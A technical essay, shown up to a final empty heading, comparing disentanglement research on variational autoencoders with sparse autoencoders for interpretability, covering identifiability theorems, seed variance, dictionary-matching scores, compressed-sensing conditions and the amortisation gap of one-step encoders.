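# What Disentanglement Research Teaches About Sparse Autoencoders

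## Two attempts to find the parts of a representation without labels

A neural network represents each input internally as long lists of numbers. A single number rarely means much on its own. In a network that processes photographs, a car's position and colour may each affect hundreds of the numbers, and any one number may depend on both. Two research programs have tried to break such representations into parts that can be understood one at a time. Both work without labels, which means the algorithm is given no information beforehand about what the parts are or which inputs contain them.

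The older program, disentanglement research, was most active in the late 2010s. Its researchers worked mostly with images and looked for a representation in which each coordinate tracks a separate property of the scene. The newer program, which took off in 2023, uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a larger network's internal states as sums of a few vectors from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on a production language model from Anthropic in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe their method as part of the wider literature on disentanglement.

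*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reported mostly negative results from more than 12,000 trained models. The disentanglement methods depended on assumptions that their designers had not stated. The quality of a run depended heavily on its random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Every score for telling a good run from a bad one required the labels that the methods were supposed to do without. SAEs also learn without labels, start from random weights and have no known correct answer to be checked against, so they may have the same faults.

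### Factors of variation and the variational autoencoder

Disentanglement research assumes that data come from a process that first picks values for a few independent properties, called the factors of variation, and then renders an observation from them. The images in dSprites, the standard test dataset, fit this description exactly, because a program drew each one by picking a shape (square, ellipse or heart), a size, a rotation and a position, then painting the result in white on black. The learning algorithm receives only the pixels. If $g$ is the list of factors and $x$ is the image, the aim is to learn a function $r(x)$ whose coordinates line up with the entries of $g$, so that moving the heart to the left changes only one coordinate of $r(x)$. Researchers never agreed on a precise definition of "line up", so Locatello and colleagues had to work with six competing scores.

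Nearly all the leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance for each of, say, ten coordinates. A random draw from the resulting bell curves gives the code $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image. For each image, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

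The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's probability distribution for this image, $q(z|x)$, is from a fixed prior, $p(z)$. Under this prior, the coordinates are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the plain VAE. The β-VAE, the best-known disentanglement method, uses a higher $\beta$.

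It is not obvious why a heavier penalty should disentangle anything. Locatello and colleagues give the algebra behind the idea. Averaged over all images, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first part is the mutual information, which measures how much the code reveals about the image. The second is the distance between $q(z)$, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and the prior. Since the prior's coordinates are independent, shrinking this distance makes the code's coordinates more nearly independent. Researchers reasoned that if the true factors are independent and the code's coordinates are too, its coordinates should match them.

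The β-VAE's penalty reduces the information in the code as well as the dependence between its coordinates, and a code with less information gives worse reconstructions. Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, therefore add a penalty on dependence alone. This penalty is the total correlation, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,\prod_j q(z_j))$, which is zero only when the coordinates are independent. FactorVAE estimates it with an extra network trained to distinguish real codes from codes with shuffled coordinates, and β-TCVAE uses a sampling formula. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II directly penalise correlations between coordinates, DIP-VAE-I in the encoder's means and DIP-VAE-II in the sampled codes. AnnealedVAE gradually increases the amount of information the code can carry during training, which is meant to make the network learn one factor at a time.

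Independence is a weak clue, though. If two independent coordinates each follow a standard bell curve, rotating the plane by 45 degrees produces two new coordinates that are also independent, but each mixes the old ones. An impossibility theorem in the 2019 paper generalizes this. Theorists use the term identifiability for cases where data and assumptions together allow only one answer, up to trivial changes such as reordering, and independence is not enough to ensure it. Something else, such as the shape of the network or quirks of the data, must lead a VAE to one independent code rather than another. Such a built-in preference among solutions that fit equally well is called an inductive bias.

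### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

SAE research instead studies activations, the vectors of numbers that a trained network computes at one layer for one token of text (a word or part of a word) or one patch of an image. These vectors are hard to interpret one number at a time because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one proposed explanation, called superposition. On this hypothesis, the studied network represents more properties, called features, than the layer has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in the space rather than its own neuron. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions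 interfere slightly with one another, so the arrangement works well only if few features are active at a time.

Put as a formula, an activation $x$ with $n$ dimensions is a sum $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$ over a large number of feature directions $f_j$, many more than $n$, with almost all the coefficients $a_j$ equal to zero. An SAE is an attempt to work backwards from many examples of $x$ to the directions and the coefficients. It has an encoder and a decoder:

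$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and the resulting sparse code $z$ records which units are active on this input and how strongly. The columns $d_1,\dots,d_m$ of the decoder matrix form the dictionary, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of a few of them. This decoder is much simpler than a VAE's, which is a deep network and can transform the code in complicated ways. Each of the $m$ units, together with its dictionary vector and its rule for activating, is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that each one matches something the network represents, though nobody knows this in advance. Cunningham and colleagues hope that for each true feature of the network, the dictionary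 will contain a vector close to it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs rewrite activations of 2,304 dimensions using dictionaries of 73,728 vectors. Such a dictionary is called overcomplete because it has more vectors than the activation has dimensions. The average number of latents active on one input, written L0, ranged from 80 to 320 across these SAEs. At L0 = 160, about one latent in 460 is active. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents. In the largest, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

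In the original recipe the SAE learns by minimising

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths in the sparse code, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between the two. Training could dodge the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate, so designers usually fix the vectors at length one. Later variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

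- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original design, sets negative values to zero and penalises total strength, which has the unwanted effect of weakening latents that should be fully on.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest values for each input, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
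- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the cap to a whole batch of inputs, so that some can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strength.
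- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it, so that the earliest latents cover general concepts.

The Matryoshka design addresses side effects of sparsity. Using a single latent for "red triangle" is sparser than using one for "red" and another for "triangle", so training can lower the loss by merging two properties that the network keeps separate. Bussmann and colleagues also describe a latent for female names and words that stops firing on "Lily" once a more specialised latent covers that name. Both results lower the loss, so neither is a bug in the optimiser.

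The sparsity rule in an SAE plays the same role as the independence penalty in a VAE. Many dictionaries could reconstruct the activations, and the rule selects among them. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes the hidden assumption explicit by translating the caps into statistical priors, which describe which sparse codes are likely before any data come in. The TopK and BatchTopK priors look very similar, but TopK fits a separate sparsity constraint to each input, while BatchTopK fits one to the whole batch. The derivation for BatchTopK assumes that the codes of different inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. This is an odd assumption for running text, where neighbouring tokens usually share a subject.

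The two programs differ greatly in how many factors they expect to find. As Templeton and colleagues point out, disentanglement research generally assumes no more factors than the representation has dimensions, while dictionary learning, the older family of methods to which SAEs belong, is built for cases with more. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge a problem the two programs share. Their loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and they have no principled way to know whether they struck the right balance between reconstruction and sparsity. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example. An SAE with an infinite dictionary and one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by devoting a separate vector to every possible activation, so it would have an excellent loss even though its dictionary had no structure.

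### Comparing two dictionaries

The most common measure of an SAE's fit is explained variance, which Korznikov and colleagues write as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

An explained variance of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues each reached at least 0.65. Explained variance measures the accuracy of the sum $\hat{x}$, not of the pieces that went into it, so two SAEs with quite different dictionaries can get the same score.

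Researchers compare the pieces by the angle between their dictionary vectors. The cosine similarity of $a$ and $b$ is $\langle a,b\rangle / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two random vectors nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so a high value is unlikely to occur by chance.

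The next problem is deciding which vectors to compare, because the order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling an SAE's latents gives weight matrices that look nothing like the old ones but compute exactly the same function. An easy remedy is to find, for each vector in one dictionary, its nearest neighbour in the other, and to average the similarities. Korznikov and colleagues use nearest neighbours in this way to check each true feature in synthetic data, where they know the ground truth. But several vectors can share the same neighbour, so ten near-copies of one vector would count as ten successes.

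One-to-one matching rules this out. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs every latent in the first SAE with a different latent in the second so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose run it twice, on the encoder vectors and on the decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared if both runs give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In their data, nearest-neighbour search gave almost the same proportion of shared latents. The threshold is just loose enough to admit a vector that blends two perpendicular features in equal parts, since its cosine similarity to each is 0.71.

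Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, skip the threshold and report the average over the best one-to-one matching, a score that they borrow from independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals:

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}.$$

Here $M$ runs over all one-to-one pairings and $n$ is the size of the smaller dictionary. This mean matched similarity measures agreement between seeds when it is applied to two training runs, and recovery when it is applied to one run and a known set of true features. Two runs can agree with each other and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't establish recovery. The average also hides how similarity varies across vectors. A score of 0.6 could come from a dictionary in which every vector roughly reappears, or from one in which half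 reappear almost exactly and the others hardly at all. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) avoids that ambiguity by estimating, for each latent, the probability that an independently trained SAE will contain a similar one.

### The 2019 experiments

Locatello and colleagues tested six disentanglement methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two DIP-VAEs) under equal conditions. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths, set by the weight on its special penalty or by its information budget, with 50 random seeds per strength on each of seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same convolutional architecture, a code of ten coordinates, the same optimiser and the same number of training steps. Four of the datasets were standard (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D). The other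 three were versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or a background patch from Munch's *The Scream*.

The true factors were known for every image, so each model could be given all six disentanglement scores. One of these, the Mutual Information Gap, takes the information that the most informative coordinate carries about a factor, subtracts the information that the second most informative coordinate carries, and scales the result. The gap for an object's size is wide when only one coordinate tracks size and narrow when two track it about equally well. Computing this score requires knowing the size of the object in each image. The other five scores also require true factor values, or control over the program that generates the images. All the scores except Modularity tended to rank the models similarly, though how similarly depended on the dataset.

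As the penalty grew, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as intended. But the representation people use afterwards is the encoder's vector of means, without the random draw, and the total correlation of these means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations among the means directly.

Locatello and colleagues are best known for finding that disentanglement scores depend heavily on the random seed. The method explained 37% of the variance in scores, on average over datasets and metrics, and the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, the only other thing that differed between runs. In many cases, a model with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

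The figures behind these averages vary widely. Averaging the published figures over the six scores shows that the method alone explained about 65% of the variance on SmallNORB but only 19% on dSprites with a noisy background. It explained 1% for one pairing of score and dataset and 89% for another. The shares also depend on the range of strengths in the experiment. With a wider range, the settings would have explained more of the variance and the seed less. The 41% figure is therefore specific to this experiment, but it does show that on most of these datasets, anyone who trained one model per method and compared the scores could easily have picked the wrong method as the best.

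Variation between seeds would be only a nuisance if one could train fifty models and keep the best, but that requires a way to recognise the best one without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried the obvious candidates, including reconstruction error and total correlation, and found no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tested whether settings chosen with labels on one dataset would work on another, and found that little of the benefit carried over. In each trial, they picked a seed, a metric and a dataset at random, found the method and regularization strength with the highest score, and compared a model trained with those settings under a new seed against a model picked at random. The model with the chosen settings did at least as well as the random one in 80.7% of trials when the metric and dataset stayed the same, 62.6% when only the metric changed, 59.3% when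 only the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both changed. Guessing would score about 50%, or slightly more because ties count as wins.

The last experiment tested a claim made by advocates of disentanglement, that a later task should need fewer labelled examples if the representation already separates the factors. Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. A representation that lets a classifier learn from few examples should have a high ratio. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably correlated with higher ratios, apart from a few combinations of score and dataset, such as two of the scores on Shapes3D. Higher scores were correlated with better accuracy on the dSprites family, but that may only be because some of the scores also reward representations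 for carrying more information.

This negative result is weaker than the one about seeds, and the paper itself cautions that it should be interpreted with care. Few of the models were well disentangled, which limits what the test can show about disentanglement. The ratio is also a crude measure, because a representation that is useless at both sample sizes gets a high value. The classifiers were trained only on the simplest possible task. The paper did not test other uses, such as fairness and interpretability, and interpretability matters most for SAEs.

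The experiments used only images, mostly synthetic ones, with a small number of factors that varied independently. These conditions probably favored the methods, which assume independence. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 14,000 models and added an eighth dataset and a seventh score. It reached the same main conclusions and also found that the scores differ systematically in what they measure as disentangled.

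The list of things to check carries over to SAEs, but none of these percentages does directly. The 41% describes how much a model's quality, judged against known factors, varied with the seed. Studies that retrain SAEs mostly measure whether two dictionaries contain the same vectors, and two dictionaries can differ a lot while being equally good or equally bad.

| Finding about disentanglement, 2019 | Question about SAEs |
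|---|---|
| Without assumptions about both method and data, no method can single out the true factors. | Does sparsity, with a linear decoder, single out one dictionary, and do real activations satisfy the conditions? |
| Training made sampled codes less dependent, while the means that people use often became more so. | Does good reconstruction from few latents go together with recovery of the network's features? |
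| The seed accounted for 41% of the variance in scores, the method for 37%. | How much of a dictionary returns under a new seed, and does the choice of SAE variant matter more than seed and settings? |
| No label-free score reliably picked out the good models. | Can the usual SAE scores tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one? |
| Higher scores did not reliably reduce the data that later tasks needed. | Do SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks? |

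## What the mathematics says about unique recovery

### Two sets of factors, one set of images

Suppose that a program draws images from two independent factors, an object's horizontal position $g_1$ and its size $g_2$, each following a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

$$h_1 = \frac{g_1+g_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{g_2-g_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Like $g_1$ and $g_2$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent and standard normal, but moving the object without resizing it changes both $h_1$ and $h_2$. A second program could pick random values for $h_1$ and $h_2$, rotate them back into a position and a size, and then paint exactly as the first program does. The two programs would produce every image with the same probability, so a learning algorithm that sees only the images, however many there are, cannot tell whether it should report $g_1$ and $g_2$ or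 $h_1$ and $h_2$.

This could be a quirk of the normal distribution, which looks the same from every angle. Locatello and colleagues proved that it isn't. Their theorem covers any $d>1$ independent factors with a density $p(g)=\prod_i p(g_i)$. For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, each mapping the range of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

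- $f(g)$ has the same distribution as $g$.
- $\partial f_i/\partial g_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere, for every $i$ and $j$, so that every new coordinate depends on every old factor.

One can build such an $f$ by stretching each factor's scale until the factor follows a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. This works even for uniform factors, where a plain rotation would be detectable because it tilts the square of possible values. A representation that perfectly disentangles $g$ completely entangles $f(g)$, and the images are the same whether the factors are taken to be $g$ or $f(g)$.

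A related result in independent component analysis dates from 1999. Nonlinear mixtures generally cannot be unmixed from the data alone, although linear mixtures of non-Gaussian signals have a unique solution. Locatello and colleagues prove their theorem only for independent factors, though they expect it to extend to dependent ones. They also note that it does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method's inductive bias must then favour solutions that match how the data arose.

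### What broke the tie in VAEs

Some β-VAEs did separate position from size, so something must have favoured the right rotation. In practice, the encoder outputs one variance per coordinate and no correlations. This programming convenience keeps the noise in the code along the coordinate axes, which favours some rotations over others. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that the objective as theorists usually write it favours no rotation, because rotating the code and rotating it back in the decoder leaves its value unchanged.

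Near a single image, let $J_j$ be the change in the decoder's output per unit change in coordinate $j$. Noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$ on each coordinate adds an expected error of $\sum_j \sigma_j^2\|J_j\|^2$, while the Kullback–Leibler penalty penalizes small variances through the term $-\tfrac12\sum_j \log\sigma_j^2$. Once training has found the best variances, the remaining loss increases with the product of the lengths $\|J_j\|$. Rotating the code does not change the volume of the box with the vectors $J_j$ as its edges, and for a given volume the product of the edge lengths is smallest when the edges are perpendicular. Training therefore rotates the code until each coordinate changes the pixels in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation in a dataset.

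Perpendicular effects on pixels need not correspond to factors such as position and size. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2023) attributes the match between them to the benchmark images. In these datasets, the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images tends to grow with the difference between their factor values, since a shape that has moved slightly still overlaps its old position. Noise in the code makes the decoder mix up images with nearby codes, so the loss is lowest when those images have similar pixels.

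To remove the match between pixel distances and factor distances, Michlo and colleagues built XYSquares, a dataset in which three coloured squares, each eight pixels wide, move in steps of eight pixels on a 64-pixel canvas. A person immediately sees six factors, two coordinates for each square. But a square that moves never overlaps its old position, so one step changes the pixels exactly as much as seven steps do. VAE methods failed to disentangle these images, but succeeded after the researchers changed the reconstruction loss so that its distances reflected the factors.

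Michlo and colleagues conclude that the data and the loss explain disentanglement, rather than any special feature of the algorithms. That is a little too strong, since distances alone don't determine the rotation, as they point out. Their finding complements that of Rolínek and colleagues. Axis-aligned noise selected a solution, and the benchmark images happened to make it the right one. Neither effect depended on the factors being independent, which was the methods' stated rationale.

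### Sparse causes leave visible lines

SAEs rest on the stronger assumptions that the causes mix linearly and that few are active at once. Linear mixing rules out the stretching functions in the 2019 theorem, because a decoder that only adds vectors cannot undo them. It still allows plain rotations, so if a network's features were normally distributed, a rotated dictionary would fit the activations as well as the true one.

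Sparsity makes it possible to identify the correct rotation. If two features have perpendicular directions and only one is active at a time, the activations lie on two lines instead of forming a round cloud. Plotting them shows where the features point. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees still reconstructs every point, but it needs two active latents where the true dictionary needs one. More features in the same plane would only add more lines, so the directions can still be recovered when there are more features than dimensions, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

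*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives the short proof. Suppose the data contain one example of each true vector $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and another dictionary of $m$ vectors reproduces each example with one active latent. Then every $a_i$ is a multiple of some vector in the new dictionary. Two different $a_i$ cannot be multiples of the same vector, because they would then be parallel. So the new dictionary contains the same $m$ directions, perhaps in another order and with other lengths.

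When two features can be active together, the activations fill planes instead of lines. The lines are still recoverable, because the plane for "cat" and "black" and the plane for "cat" and "asleep" meet along the line for "cat". This works only if "cat" occurs with more than one other feature and the space has enough dimensions. In three dimensions, any two different planes through the origin meet in a line, so pairs with no feature in common would create false lines. In four or more dimensions, the planes for such pairs can meet at the origin alone.

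### The classical conditions

Hillar and Sommer extended this to any number $k$ of active features. They require that no activation has two different codes with at most $k$ active latents under the true dictionary, which means that any $2k$ of the dictionary's vectors are linearly independent. Given enough suitably varied data, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most $k$ active latents then matches the true dictionary up to order and scale, and so do its codes. This holds whichever algorithm finds the dictionary. Under these conditions, we could confirm success without labels by checking for perfect reconstruction at the right sparsity, which we could not do with any score in disentanglement research.

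However, the proof needs examples of every possible combination of $k$ features, and $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ random examples are sufficient. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on 512 million activations. If the data had 4,096 true features with 40 active at a time, the formula would give more than $10^{98}$ examples. Hillar and Sommer acknowledge that their sample sizes could be improved, but another difficulty is that most combinations of 40 features never occur in real text.

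Stricter conditions on the dictionary also allow for some noise or for a practical algorithm. The simplest uses coherence, $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two dictionary vectors. Codes with $k$ active latents are unique whenever $k < \tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$. But $\mu$ can't be arbitrarily small when there are more vectors than dimensions. For 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, the size that Nelson and colleagues used, $\mu$ is at least about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents.

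The restricted isometry property is more generous because it looks at groups of vectors together instead of the worst pair. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some $\delta<1$ and every sparse code $z$, where $D$ is the matrix of dictionary vectors. In words, decoding roughly preserves the length of a code. If the property holds for codes with up to $2k$ active latents, uniqueness follows in one line: when $Dz=Dz'$, the difference $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and decodes to zero, so its own length must be zero.

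Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that random dictionaries very probably have the property when the number of dimensions $n$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(m/k)$. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound, without its constant, to map where recovery from neural networks should be possible. Suppose a network has 2,304 dimensions and as many features as the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues have latents, with 160 features active at a time. Then $k\log(m/k)$ is about 980, so recovery would be possible if the constant were below about 2.3. The formula alone does not determine whether it is.

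Even when a unique answer exists, it can be too hard to compute. Finding the best code for one activation, even with a known dictionary, means choosing among about $10^{96}$ sets of latents for an SAE of the size above. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Checking whether a dictionary has the restricted isometry property is also NP-hard. For well-behaved dictionaries, fast methods such as L1 minimisation find the right code. But an SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and its loss has many local minima, so training runs with different seeds can learn different dictionaries even when the best solution is unique.

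### Dictionaries of the wrong size

Hillar and Sommer compare only dictionaries with the same number of vectors, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let the size vary. They assume that a network has $M$ features with at most $K$ active at a time, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with varied strengths. They prove that any other well-conditioned dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly needs at least $K$ active latents on some input, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ vectors. The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with more than $M$ vectors and $K$ active latents, so it doesn't rule out redundant ones.

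A further theorem, which they call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small. It no longer requires every combination to occur. Instead, each feature must sometimes appear without each other feature, and the strengths must be well spread out. If the SAE has $m$ latents, the right sparsity, and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

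$$p_i \;\ge\; C\,T(m),$$

where $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common and $C$ is a constant. A feature is safe, roughly, if it is more common than everything the dictionary has to leave out put together.

This guarantee is useful but weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls off as $1/i^2$, the number of features it covers grows only as $\sqrt m$. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, that is 256 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and suspect that the bound is loose.

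### When two training runs must agree

Locatello, the first author of the 2019 disentanglement study, is also the last author of *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson and colleagues. The paper defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This is a narrower question than whether the SAE finds the true features, but researchers can test it on a real network, where the true features are unknown. If two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

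The impossibility theorem shows that a fixed dictionary does not uniquely determine the codes. For example, in two dimensions, let the dictionary contain $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, and let two latents be active. The activation $(3,3)$ equals three times the first vector plus three times the second. It also equals $\sqrt5$ times the third plus $\sqrt5$ times the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but they have no latent in common. An L1 penalty would favour the second code here, because its coefficients sum to about 4.5 instead of 6, but a TopK SAE's cap on the number of active latents would not favour either.

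Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which any continuous sparse encoder that uses the ambiguous directions can be matched in accuracy by another encoder that activates different latents for some inputs. They describe this result as well known in sparse coding, and it is weaker than their abstract suggests. The dictionary in the proof is highly artificial, since all its vectors, however many there are, lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. The theorem shows that stable dictionaries do not guarantee stable codes, but not that trained SAEs are unstable. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* reaches a similar conclusion about the correctness of codes rather than their stability: even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee the correct codes, and an upper bound on the error depends on the dictionary's coherence and the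 codes' sparsity.

The positive theorem replaces the classical conditions with weaker ones that apply only to combinations of latents that actually occur. It requires the following of both SAEs:

- Decoding roughly preserves length, as in the restricted isometry property, for all codes that use only the latents active on one or the other of two observed inputs.
- For every latent there are two inputs whose active sets share that latent and nothing else, so no latent depends on a fixed partner.
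- The strengths of the latents in each active set vary freely enough to fill a region of $k$-dimensional space.
- The reconstruction error is at most $\epsilon$ on every input, for a sufficiently small $\epsilon$.

The two dictionaries and the two sets of codes then match approximately, and the mismatch shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The proof uses the geometry of planes and lines above. Each active set in one SAE spans a flat patch, and low error forces the other SAE to have nearly the same patch. The lines where patches intersect then identify the individual vectors.

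How small $\epsilon$ must be is explicit in the proof:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures the variety of strengths. With 40 active latents and a perfect isometry ($\delta=0$), the bound is $\zeta/152$. For activations of length one, $\zeta$ cannot be much above one, so the error on every input must stay below about 0.7% of the activation's length. The typical error of their SAEs on a real language model was around 40%, far too large for the theorem to apply. Since its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, real SAEs may still agree, but the theorem would not explain why.

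After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that the original assumption guaranteed a varied batch of inputs that shared an active set in the first SAE, but the proof needed a batch that also shared one in the second. They fixed this with the stronger assumption about strengths listed above. Lean has verified versions of both theorems that don't involve probabilities, but the volume argument that derives the shared batch from the new assumption is still an ordinary written proof. They also found that two of the original assumptions were unnecessary.

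### Codes that a one-step encoder misses

All of these results assume an encoder that can find good codes. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE uses one learned encoder for every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE's approach as amortised inference, a term from statistics. The amortisation gap is the loss in quality compared with solving each problem properly.

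An arrangement from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, shows where the gap comes from. Place three dictionary vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1=(0,1),\qquad d_2=\big(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},-\tfrac12\big),\qquad d_3=\big(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},-\tfrac12\big).$$

If the true code is $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$, the activation is about $(0.17,\,0.30)$. An encoder that takes the inner product with each dictionary vector and sets negative values to zero returns $(0.3,\,0,\,0)$. The first latent is too weak, and the second is zero because $d_1$ and $d_2$ partly cancel. A solver that searched over pairs of latents would find the true code exactly.

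No choice of encoder weights fixes this for all inputs. Write the activation as $(p,q)$. The correct strength for the first latent is $q+p/\sqrt3$ when $d_2$ is the partner of $d_1$, and $q-p/\sqrt3$ when $d_3$ is. The encoder computes this latent with one matrix row and a threshold, so it can match only one of these formulas. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves the general case. Whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, an encoder of this kind has a nonzero amortisation gap, even if compressed sensing guarantees that the codes are recoverable.

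The theorem covers an encoder that must handle every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues note that it does not contradict earlier proofs that such encoders work locally or for particular distributions. The theorem also does not establish how large the gap is. The gap disappears when only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that their simplified SAE, which has no sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, recovers the true features in that limit.

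Their broader claim, that SAEs generally fail outside it, does not separate encoder failures from cases where the activation does not determine the code. In their own version of the 120-degree example, the true code is $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. It gives the same activation as $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$, because equal amounts of the three vectors cancel out. No method could recover the original code from the activation, so the encoder did not cause that part of the loss.

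One can improve on an SAE's encoder by keeping the dictionary and optimising the code for each input separately, or by using a deeper network as the encoder. Nelson and colleagues use an encoder that refines its code in five steps. Without such a change, two SAEs with identical dictionaries can give different codes. A poor encoder may also distort the dictionary, because the encoder and dictionary are trained together.

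### When the sparsest answer is wrong

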